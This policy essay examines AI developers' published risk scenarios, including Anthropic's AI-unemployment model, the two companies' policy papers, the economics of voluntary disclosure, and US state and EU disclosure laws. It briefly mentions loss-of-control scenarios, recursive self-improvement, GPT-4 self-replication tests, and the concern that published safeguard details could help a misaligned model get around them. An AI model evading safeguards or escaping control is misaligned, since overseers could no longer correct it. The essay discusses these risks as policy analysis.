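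Respondents disagree widely. Of them, 39% expect AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40% think it never will. About 30% think AI saves no time even on work that suits it, and 49% think it cuts the time by at least half. The median respondent expects AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expects people to use it for only 40% of what it can do. The median guess is that a displaced worker will take about eight months to find a job.

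Korinek and colleagues then ran each respondent's answers through the model. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. On its website, Anthropic gives these figures as 10% and around 5%, without explaining the difference. About one in ten respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

The survey didn't ask Americans about unemployment, so this result doesn't show that they expect a rate of 4.6%. It is also based only on the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. For everything the survey left out, such as the supply of capital, the economists used the substantial scenario's values, which probably moves the results towards that scenario.

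The claim that the public is near the substantial scenario also depends heavily on which survey question one uses. On the list of eight tasks, the median cognitive worker's answers imply that AI will be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030. When the pollsters asked about the worker's own job, the median answer was 27% of working hours. If the economists had used the second figure, AI's reach would have been about 17% of the economy's tasks (0.27 × 0.62), below even the modest scenario. People may underrate the threat to their own work, or they may understand their own jobs better than they understand what winning a Nobel Prize requires.

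### What the model leaves out

The model omits catastrophes, recessions and financial turmoil. It also omits any government response, although a government facing 12% unemployment would surely respond. Nor does it include the fall in demand when people who lose their jobs spend less and the firms they used to buy from lay off staff in turn. Axios adds political obstacles to the list, such as opposition to data centres or demands to pause AI.

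Korinek and colleagues also leave out robots by assuming that AI affects no physical work before 2030, which is largely why their scenarios stop at that year. The 33.6% wage gain for electricians and others in the extreme scenario depends on this assumption, so it is a poor basis for choosing a career.

Some of the model's omissions make its results too optimistic for individual workers. In the model, a software engineer who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day, although studies of displaced workers find that those who change occupation take large pay cuts. All workers within a group earn the same, so the model leaves out differences by age and location.

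The economic model's treatment of research is its oddest part compared with Anthropic's other publications. Favaro and Clark worry about recursive self-improvement, but in the model discoveries don't improve AI. The economists assume how productive AI becomes, and any self-improvement is "hard-coded" into that assumption. AI's help with research therefore adds little, and even in the extreme scenario the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030. The model cannot produce a runaway feedback loop, yet Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI.

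At least two of the economists who reviewed a draft thought the model might underestimate how far AI could speed up technological progress. The reviewers included Daron Acemoglu, whose own estimate of AI's effect on GDP is slightly below the modest scenario. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, which is reasonable because so much depends on the elasticity of 0.5. Others thought the modest scenario understates what is already visible in the data. Several wanted Anthropic to be clearer that the model ignores the extra demand from building data centres. Anthropic deserves credit for listing criticisms it has not answered, and other companies should do the same.

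### Comparing the scenarios with Amodei's forecast

Only the extreme scenario reaches the 10% to 20% unemployment that Amodei warned of, near the bottom of his range and close to his deadline. The model gives a rough idea of what his forecast requires. By early 2030, AI would be involved in 30% of all the work in the American economy, replacing the worker in nine cases out of ten and creating no new cognitive tasks for people. Anyone who finds this implausible has a good reason to doubt the forecast, though not a conclusive one, because the model excludes recessions and financial crashes, either of which could raise unemployment to 10% with much less AI.

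Amodei also forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear. This is Anthropic's most famous claim about jobs, but the company's main economic model doesn't cover it because the model doesn't distinguish junior workers from senior ones. This gap is unfortunate because Anthropic's June *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites evidence that entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations have already seen weaker employment growth.

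Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios and write that none can be ruled out today. McCrory told Axios that the future is not "an inexorable march" and that people have some control over which scenario comes about. That is true, but if the economists don't give odds, readers will supply their own. Many people will assume that the middle scenario is the most likely, and the survey result encourages that assumption. Amodei's "could" instead draws attention to the worst outcome. Neither he nor his economists have told the public how likely 10% unemployment is.

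An advantage of the paper is that people can try to measure its inputs. On the economists' assumed growth curves, adoption would rise from 10% in mid-2026 to about 14% by January 2028 in the modest scenario, 19% in the substantial one and 25% in the extreme one. These differences are small. Firms' survey answers overstate how much of their work involves AI, so the economists used their judgement to lower the Census Bureau's 18% to 10%, an adjustment larger than the 2028 gap between the modest and substantial scenarios. Unemployment won't distinguish the scenarios by then either, because almost all of the divergence between them comes after 2027. McCrory's finding that AI hasn't raised unemployment is what we would expect in any of the three.

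### Harm in the companies' policy papers

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* groups possible futures into three tiers by unemployment rate: about 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks. As with the September scenarios, Anthropic does not say how likely each tier is.

The framework describes harm to people far more vividly than the economists' model does. At 5% the headline figures look normal, but AI steadily reduces the value of skills that workers spent years learning. At 10%, job searches take years instead of months, and families put off buying homes or abandon plans for their children's education. In the highest tier the economy produces more than ever, but some people stop looking for work, use up their savings and can no longer pay the rent.

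Anthropic's remedies become more extensive as the damage grows. It would begin with investment accounts for every American, which could hold shares in AI companies, and with insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work. At about 10% it would extend unemployment benefits and support rules that limit how quickly firms displace workers, provided the rules apply to every firm. This is a striking position for a company that sells automation, though the rules would take effect only after millions of people had lost their jobs. For the highest tier, Anthropic lists ideas such as a basic income and taxes on AI use, but admits that it isn't yet ready to recommend any of them.

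Unemployment is a questionable trigger, as Anthropic's own economists later showed. In the substantial scenario, workers' share of income falls by four percentage points while unemployment stays below 5%, so the country never leaves the lowest tier. In the version of the extreme scenario with fully flexible wages, pay for cognitive work falls by more than 42%, yet overall unemployment is 3.1%, lower than it would be without AI. Under the framework, governments should also watch wages and labour's share of income, because people may keep their jobs but earn less. But it sets no threshold for either, so a government that followed the tiers literally could fail to act even if white-collar pay collapsed.

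Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the company is not seeking job displacement and is working to prevent or minimise it. It also commits $200 million to research on policies and $150 million to a fellowship programme for people early in their careers.

OpenAI has been less specific about economic harm. Its *AI at Work* (2025) placed the truth somewhere between predictions of widespread job losses and predictions of a productivity boom, though it did say that "some jobs will disappear".

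OpenAI went further in April 2026 with a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. In its main sentence on harm, quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026), OpenAI says it strongly believes that AI's benefits "will far outweigh its challenges" but is "clear-eyed" about the risks, including the disruption of jobs and entire industries. OpenAI also warns that advanced AI could worsen inequality, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper*. Neither statement includes a scenario of how these harms might unfold.

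OpenAI's proposed remedies give a better idea of how much disruption it is preparing for. Goldman (2026) reports that the company wants to rethink everything from the tax system to the length of the workday. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) lists a public wealth fund and social programmes that can respond quickly to a shock. Anthropic's modest scenario would not require all of these measures, and Anthropic mentions this kind of wealth fund only for unemployment beyond historical peaks. OpenAI may have an equally severe future in mind, or it may think a wealth fund is a good idea in any future. Readers could tell which if OpenAI tied its proposals to scenarios, as Anthropic does.

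In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the short announcement that accompanies the paper, OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people who want to develop them. That is a fair reason for its proposals to be vague, but a weaker one for its warnings, because OpenAI knows more than almost anyone about what its models will soon be able to do. Salvaggio, a critic of the company, complains in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026) that the paper "fixates on possibility". He accuses OpenAI of promising too much, but not of spreading alarm.

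OpenAI and Anthropic both want better data on how AI is affecting work. OpenAI has argued that AI's effect on jobs is hard to predict and has called for continuing reports on AI's impact from leading developers and governments. Anthropic wants the government to require AI developers, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their models and how that use affects workers.

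## What are the reasons for publishing?

There are four reasons for AI developers to publish risk scenarios. First, they know more than outsiders about the risks of their own systems and how people use them. Second, people who face a serious danger have a right to know about it. Third, a warning gives people time to prepare. Fourth, a published scenario gives outsiders a record they can hold the company to. Critics raise a good objection to each reason, and ask why a company that believes its own warnings doesn't stop building AI.

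### What only developers know

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the various risks are. At the time, the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. The signatories didn't expect all the companies to volunteer it, because the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

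The signatures show how hard it was to speak publicly. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four current employees signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed the letter by name while working for a leading developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had lost his OpenAI equity by opting out of a confidentiality agreement so that he could criticise the company, according to Quartz.

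Hilton and colleagues asked companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk, give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, tolerate open criticism, and not punish people who go public after other routes have failed. They did not ask companies to publish scenarios. Their letter supports the premise that developers know more than the rest of us, but it also warns against relying on developers to share what they know.

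Governments know more than they did in 2024 because California and the European Union now receive confidential reports, but the public has learned less. California's SB 53 also protects employees who work on safety if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but not if they report it to a newspaper.

Staff also seem more willing to speak under their own names. Evan Hubinger was leading a team at Anthropic when he publicly estimated the odds of human extinction. But most of the 2024 signatories were from OpenAI, so his example is weak evidence about whether employees there feel safer.

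Dario Amodei wants the law to go further, arguing in a January essay that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" covering every frontier AI company (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). This makes sense because, under a voluntary system, outsiders learn most about the companies that are already the most open.

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no reason for developers to publish scenarios. A developer may know that an unreleased model can break into a bank's computers, but it has no special knowledge of how the bank, the police or a foreign government would respond, and most steps in a scenario are responses like these. On this view, developers should publish their test results and leave the speculation to people who study banks and governments.

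As this objection says, inside knowledge is mainly a reason to publish measurements, but outsiders often can't tell which measurements matter until someone explains what the measured behavior might lead to. For example, Favaro and Clark's fear that faults compound from one model to the next shows why a developer should publish how often each generation misbehaves. The argument is therefore strongest when at least one step in a scenario depends on inside information and the company releases that information too.

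### What people in danger have a right to know

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to save five minutes by jumping a drawbridge as it opens, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, but Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his models might put at risk.

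The argument for publishing is that developers expose people to a risk they did not choose, and people can't judge or resist a risk that nobody has described to them. Bengio argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that a company pursuing profit has reason to neglect such a risk, because everyone shares the harm from a disaster.

The public can't consent to AI the way a patient consents to surgery. A patient can refuse, but if every person on Earth could veto AI, a single objector would stop it. The same rule would have stopped most of the technology that made the world rich. Telling people about a risk they can't refuse is not asking for their consent. Häggström accepts this and proposes collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in August 2025 that neither condition was met.

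His reply works best for citizens of the countries where the developers are based, since a Kenyan, for example, can't vote on American law. But people without a veto can still act on a warning by protesting, suing or choosing a different career, and most of us would want to know about a danger even if we could do nothing about it. People therefore still have a right to know about the risk, though publishing a warning doesn't give a company permission to take it.

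People also need to know the total risk, which they can't get from reports on one model at a time. Häggström cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. If developers instead accepted 2% for each new model, and the risks were independent, the chance of surviving every release would fall below one half at the 35th (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49). Real risks are not independent, since similar models share faults, but the calculation shows how individually tolerable risks could add up to an intolerable one.

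### The physicists who asked whether the air would burn

A small group has privately judged a risk to everyone before. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, starting a chain of reactions that might spread through the whole atmosphere. In an interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, recalled that Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, while Bethe did the calculation and found the disaster "incredibly unlikely". At the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite.

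Compton may have been less sure. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he had approved the test after putting the odds that it would kill everyone at slightly less than one in three million. Bethe said she had completely misunderstood Compton, and that there was no chance at all. If Buck was right, a test in which the public had no say carried an expected toll of several hundred deaths, since more than two billion people were alive at the time.

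Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, and found no danger even on very generous assumptions about the bomb's heat. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that the paper stayed classified until 1973. Häggström stresses its last sentence, which calls further work "highly desirable", and thinks the project went ahead with Trinity despite that doubt. But the paper was written after the test, so it is poor evidence of what the physicists believed beforehand.

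After the war, physicists could explain to the public why they thought a nuclear bomb would not ignite the air or ocean. Bethe (1946) did so before the Navy's bomb tests that year. He wrote that the air or water around a bomb reaches about a million degrees, while the centre of an ordinary star reaches about 20 million, and even there the relevant reactions take millions of years. Readers with some physics could check this argument. Bethe also wanted a fresh analysis before anyone tested an improved bomb.

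The case for disclosure is stronger for AI today than it was for the atomic bomb in 1945. The Manhattan Project physicists could not discuss the danger without revealing a secret weapon in wartime, while AI companies sell their products to the public. The physicists also had a well-tested theory that gave a clear answer. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI, and several of the people building it think the danger is real.

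However, part of the story is a reason not to publish. In 1991, Bethe still had to explain that the fear was "absolute nonsense". People can keep fearing a scenario after it has been refuted, although in this case the public heard about it from a disputed interview, not a careful paper.

Häggström compares the physicists' doubts with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, but that the risks needed more research. Unlike the physicists, OpenAI published its doubts. It also released the model, so people learned about the risk without getting any more say in it.

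### Time to prepare

Bengio argues that warnings must come early because laws, regulators and treaties take years, if not decades, to set up, and nobody knows when AI will match human experts. Anthropic's chief executive makes a similar point about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

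A warning gives people time to prepare only if they can act on it. An agency that retrains people who lose their jobs would have reason to worry if it read that "AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", but it wouldn't know what to do. Anthropic's extreme economic scenario is more useful because the agency could use it to plan for moving office workers into trades and care work, and to estimate how many training places it might need. The agency still couldn't tell which towns would need those places or how old its students would be.

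A hospital can prepare for the botnet attack Amodei describes by keeping backups offline and practising treating patients without computers. It doesn't need to know why a swarm of AI agents would attack. His account of an engineered plague is less useful, because a hospital would need to know roughly how many patients to expect and whether the disease would spread through the air. It wouldn't need the recipe, which nobody should publish. Only developers and governments, not hospitals, can act on Favaro and Clark's loss-of-control scenario.

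Publishing probabilities with the scenarios also helps readers decide which preparations are worth paying for. Suppose the backups and drills cost $1 million and would save the hospital $40 million in an attack. They are worth paying for if the chance of an attack is above 2.5%. If the scenario doesn't include a probability, the hospital has to guess whether the chance is that high. Ordinary criminals also attack hospitals, so this hospital should probably pay for the backups and drills anyway. The agency has a harder decision, because it would waste a lot of money if it hired hundreds of teachers for a wave of unemployment that never came.

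The main objection to early warnings is that false alarms cost money and may lead people who prepared for a disaster that didn't happen to ignore the next warning. Bengio answers that uncertainty about the date is a reason to start now, since a government that waits for certainty may have no time left. This argument is convincing for slow and fairly cheap work, such as drafting a law or training inspectors, but much less so for expensive measures that an agency could introduce within months. A company can help by naming the early signs that should prompt people to do more.

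### A record to hold the company to

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, described the 2023 statement on extinction as a warning about technology that the signatories were building. The statement is already a kind of record, because if a catastrophe happens, no company whose head signed it can claim that nobody saw the danger. But it contains no specific commitments, so it is hard to show that a company has broken it.

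The more detailed a published scenario is, the better it records which dangers the developer foresaw. If Anthropic's own agents built the botnet that Amodei fears, investigators could ask what the company had done about the danger since he described it in September 2026.

The oil company Exxon shows what can happen without such a record. In 2015, journalists revealed that its scientists had been warning executives about global warming since at least 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared 16 temperature projections by the scientists, found in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003, with the temperatures that followed.

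Of the 16 projections by Exxon's scientists, 10 (63%) matched the observed warming, or 10 of 12 (83%) if each graph or table counts once. On average the scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which agrees with independent projections from the same era. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is perfect and zero is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 67% to 75%, depending on the method and on which projections were included. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38% to 66% on the simpler method.

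In 2000 Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, publicly wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions", although the company's own scientists had been making them for two decades. Cities, counties and states have since filed dozens of lawsuits against Exxon and other companies, accusing them of deception and of responsibility for climate damage. Two of the three researchers have given expert input to some of these cases, but anyone can check their comparison against the temperature record.

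Exxon hid only part of the science. Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers, and one of them contained the projection with the highest skill score, 99%. Exxon knew about as much as academic and government scientists did, but for decades the public had no proof that the company's own staff had told its managers the same thing.

AI differs from the Exxon case in at least three respects. Leading AI companies have publicised the dangers of AI, while Exxon cast doubt on global warming. The closest parallel to Exxon's conduct is Jacob Coxon's unconfirmed claim that AI executives are more frightened in private than in public. AI companies also have much more information that outsiders lack than Exxon did, because no university can test a model that a company hasn't released. Finally, Exxon's scientists projected temperatures, which thermometers can measure, so their success is no reason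 to trust an AI company's forecast of unemployment or extinction.

If people sue a company after a disaster, it could also use its published warnings as proof that it was honest. The risk of being quoted in court is also one of several incentives to stay silent, and it may lead the company's lawyers to make the next scenario vaguer. Despite these problems, a published scenario still establishes what the company knew and when, and outsiders don't have to wait 38 years for someone to find the memos. The scenario would be much more useful if the company also wrote down what it would do when the first steps came true.

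### Why don't they stop building?

Many people respond to these warnings by saying that a company should stop making a product it believes could kill everyone. If it carries on, they think it either doesn't believe the warning or is being reckless. Alberto notes that some readers of Amodei's September essay took it for marketing, while others thought slowing down was nowhere near enough and the technology had to stop.

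Amodei replies that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks that building too fast is reckless. Anthropic's answer is a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its safeguards. In November, Amodei added that both whether and how companies build AI matter.

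Amodei offers some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's practices. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it is an anecdote from someone with a stake in the answer. Zvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes its rivals race harder too. He doesn't think even the best current safeguards are close to adequate, in which case spreading them does too little to make up for a faster race.

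Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects instead to the industry policing itself, though he is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei warns about, and he wants regulation to change what companies gain by racing. His point applies even if Amodei is right that careful builders reduce the risk, because someone else should judge how careful a builder is.

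These critics object to what the company does, and none of them gives it a reason to keep its scenarios private. If building AI is reckless, building it without publishing the scenarios is worse, because the public faces the same danger and knows less about it. The company's warnings can also be true even if it is hypocritical to give them.

Anthropic's defence of building AI depends on comparing a world in which it continues with one in which it stops. It ought to publish a scenario describing who would take the lead if it stopped, how much time the world would gain or lose, and which safeguards would disappear. Critics such as Zvi Mowshowitz could then dispute the steps in Anthropic's reasoning as well as its motives.

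## Would companies publish bad news without a legal duty?

The public has good reasons to want risk scenarios from AI companies, but these scenarios can alarm customers, attract regulators and be quoted in lawsuits, so a company may prefer not to write them. According to a well-known argument in economics, no law is needed under the right conditions, because customers assume the worst about any company that stays silent, which leads companies to publish even their bad news.

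### How silence gives a company away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose that many AI developers test their models for safety and get scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Customers can't see unpublished scores, but they know every developer has one, and they pay more for safer models. A model that scores 0.7 is worth 0.7 to them. Publishing a score is free, and anyone can check a published score, so developers can't lie about theirs.

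If no developer publishes, customers assume that every model is average and pay 0.5. A developer that scored 0.9 could get a higher price by publishing, so it publishes, and so does every other developer above 0.5. Customers then know that the silent developers scored between 0 and 0.5, and they pay only 0.25 for those models. Now every developer above 0.25 wants to publish. The price of a silent developer's model falls to 0.125, then to 0.0625, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

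The theory fits AI only in part. Leading developers published safety frameworks and system cards before any American law required them to. California's legislators acknowledged this in the findings at the start of SB 53, which the AGORA database reproduces, but they also found that not every developer was reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

### Two reasons to stay silent

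One reason is that publishing can be expensive, a case Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) analyzed. Suppose publishing a score costs a developer 0.1, and every developer scoring below *t* stays silent. Customers pay the silent developers their average score, *t*/2. A developer that scored exactly *t* gets *t* − 0.1 if it publishes and *t*/2 if it doesn't, so it is indifferent when *t* = 0.2.

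Developers that score below 0.2 therefore stay silent, and customers pay each of them 0.1. A developer that scored 0.15 would rather accept 0.1 than publish and keep only 0.05 after the 0.1 cost of publishing. More developers stay silent when publishing costs more. If it cost 0.3, every developer below 0.6 would stay silent.

AI developers do face risks of this kind. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company that reveals how it divides its computing power could tip off rivals about a new training run. If it reveals a big shift towards internal use, its rivals may speed up their own research. Details of safeguards could also help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can avoid most of these risks by keeping sensitive details out of their public summaries.

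The other reason, which Ronald Dye described in 1985, is that a silent company may have nothing to publish. Suppose again that publishing is free, but only half of the developers have run the test, and customers don't know which half. A developer with a bad score can then stay silent and look the same to customers as one that has no score.

Again, let *t* be the score below which developers with results stay silent. The silent group contains all the untested developers, whose models are worth 0.5 on average, and the tested developers below *t*, whose models are worth *t*/2 on average. Customers pay the average for the whole group:

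(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × *t* × *t*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × *t*)

A tested developer stays silent if this price is higher than its own score, so at the cut-off score, *t*, the price equals *t*. That gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, and *t* is about 0.41. About 71% of all developers are then silent, and about 29% of the silent ones are hiding a bad result. Customers know that some silent developers are hiding bad results, but they can't tell which ones.

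If 90% of developers had run the test, the cut-off would fall to about 0.24, because silence would be much more suspicious. A government can therefore get more bad news published by requiring companies to run tests and say that they have run them, even if it doesn't require them to publish the results. Without such a rule, a company that expects bad results may prefer not to run the test.

This second problem applies to many of the numbers the public most wants to see. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it has an official estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. The company may have one and keep it private, or it may never have tried to produce one.

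### Why scenarios are a harder case

In both models, anyone can check what a company publishes, but this is seldom possible with a scenario. A company can publish a mild scenario to look responsible, or a frightening one to look important, without stating anything false.

The models also assume that the people who hear the bad news can punish the company by paying less. This works for a car that injures its driver, but much less well for a car that pollutes the air. An engineered plague would mostly kill people who had never paid for an AI model. An office worker who loses her job to AI may never have been a customer either, while the employer who replaced her was, and may have been glad of the savings. Customers have little reason to demand a scenario in which other people suffer. (Investors have more reason to, and securities law gives them some protection, but it concerns their money and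 not the public's safety.)

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative, but that it becomes vaguer the more the speaker's and listener's interests differ.

Suppose the risk from AI is somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The government wants the strictness of its rules to match the risk, so for a risk of 0.6 it wants rules of strictness 0.6. A company knows the true risk but always wants rules that are 0.1 less strict. If the government believed whatever number the company gave, the company would understate the risk by 0.1. The government would expect this and correct for it, so the company would understate the risk further, and soon the government would stop believing the company's numbers.

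The government can still believe a vaguer statement. In this example, the most that the company can credibly say is whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The government then sets its rules at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for a low report and 0.85 for a high one. The company gains nothing by lying. When the true risk is exactly 0.7, it wants rules of 0.6, which is equally far from both. It prefers the looser rules when the risk is below 0.7 and the stricter ones when the risk is above 0.7.

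The government learns something from this, but it can't tell a risk of 0.1 from a risk of 0.6. If the company wanted rules at least 0.25 less strict, it couldn't credibly tell the government anything.

Unlike the company in the example, real companies have a bias whose direction outsiders dispute. Jacob Coxon thinks AI executives soften their warnings for the press, while many critics think they exaggerate. Readers who don't know the direction of the bias can't correct for it. Not everything companies publish is cheap talk, however. Anthropic's economists attached a long list of assumptions and formulas to a scenario with 11.9% unemployment, so outsiders can at least check the arithmetic. No law required this. Some companies clearly do publish bad news voluntarily, but we can't infer much from that about what they or their rivals leave out.

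### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported an allegation that OpenAI was leaving out bad news about jobs. Four sources close to the situation claimed to the magazine that the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). At least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left.

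OpenAI researcher Tom Cunningham quit in September 2025 and later joined METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* paraphrases the message more harshly, saying the team was already more or less functioning as that arm.

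OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. That may be true, but a team with a wider scope can still hold back a paper.

The evidence against OpenAI is suggestive but limited. Most of the sources are anonymous, and Gizmodo doesn't identify any study the company blocked. Cunningham's message is stronger evidence because he worked on the team and put his name to it.

The way OpenAI organised the team also gives some reason for suspicion. Gizmodo reports that the company's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, managed the research and reported to Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, who is known for damage control in politics and business. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That finding may well be correct, but we would expect OpenAI to publish such a result whether or not it was hiding worse ones.

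Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, complained before Cunningham did. He left in 2024 because the limits on publishing had become too much for him, though his explanation was milder than Cunningham's. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. If each reviewer asks for one small cut, a company can end up leaving out a lot of bad news without anyone deciding to suppress it.

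OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper shows the company is willing to mention harm to jobs in general terms. But the allegation concerns data, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has unfavourable results or no results, which is the position Dye described.

### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois now have laws on disclosing catastrophic risk, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table lists the duties of these large developers.

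| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Public | Safety framework; a report on each new model, with summaries of its risk assessments | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit, with redactions | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
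| Officials only | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | As in New York | Full framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents |
| Definition of catastrophe | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | As in California | As in California | "Systemic risk", with no fixed number of deaths or amount of damage |
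| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three state laws are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. Illinois's law goes furthest. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it is the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors see the unredacted documents, and the developer can't tie their pay to the result. But the auditors check whether the developer has complied with the law, which doesn't require developers to write scenarios.

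The public learns about incidents late and in little detail. California's emergency office will publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. New York will start in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. In all three states, developers can also black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They normally have to explain why and must keep the full version for five years.

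California's legislators added some of the law's secrecy late. An analysis from the California Legislature lists amendments that removed risk assessments of internal models from the public part of the bill and made the summaries confidential. Readers of *When AI builds itself* might think this was a mistake, since the dangers Favaro and Clark describe begin with models used inside the company. The legislators argued that these assessments could contain information that threatens public safety. That is a sensible reason to withhold some details but a weak reason to withhold everything.

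The definition of catastrophe also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so Boaz Barak's "hot mess" of smaller failures might never count. A company could comply with all three laws without considering the kind of bad outcome Barak thinks is most likely.

The European code covers more. Its definition of systemic risk, taken from the EU's AI Act, includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code is also the only one of the four texts that explicitly calls for risk scenarios, though the public gets summaries at most. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still find another way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

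Charnock and colleagues found that neither the European nor the Californian rules specify which facts about internal models a company should make public. The European code does ask for a description of how a company uses its model, including to develop other models.

### Are the penalties large enough?

The American penalties are small. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, which has revenue of $500 million. For Anthropic, it is about a millionth of the company's value in June 2026. California's legislators had planned a maximum of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. By contrast, a company with worldwide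 revenue of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million under the AI Act.

A company that cared only about money might risk an American fine to keep a damaging result private. Most companies also care about bad publicity and how regulators will treat them next time, so the laws probably influence them more than the fines alone would.

Another weakness of the state laws is that they give companies a reason to promise less. A large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. This rule is meant to make companies keep their promises, but phrases such as "may consider", which Stelling and colleagues found in existing frameworks, are harder to violate than a clear commitment.

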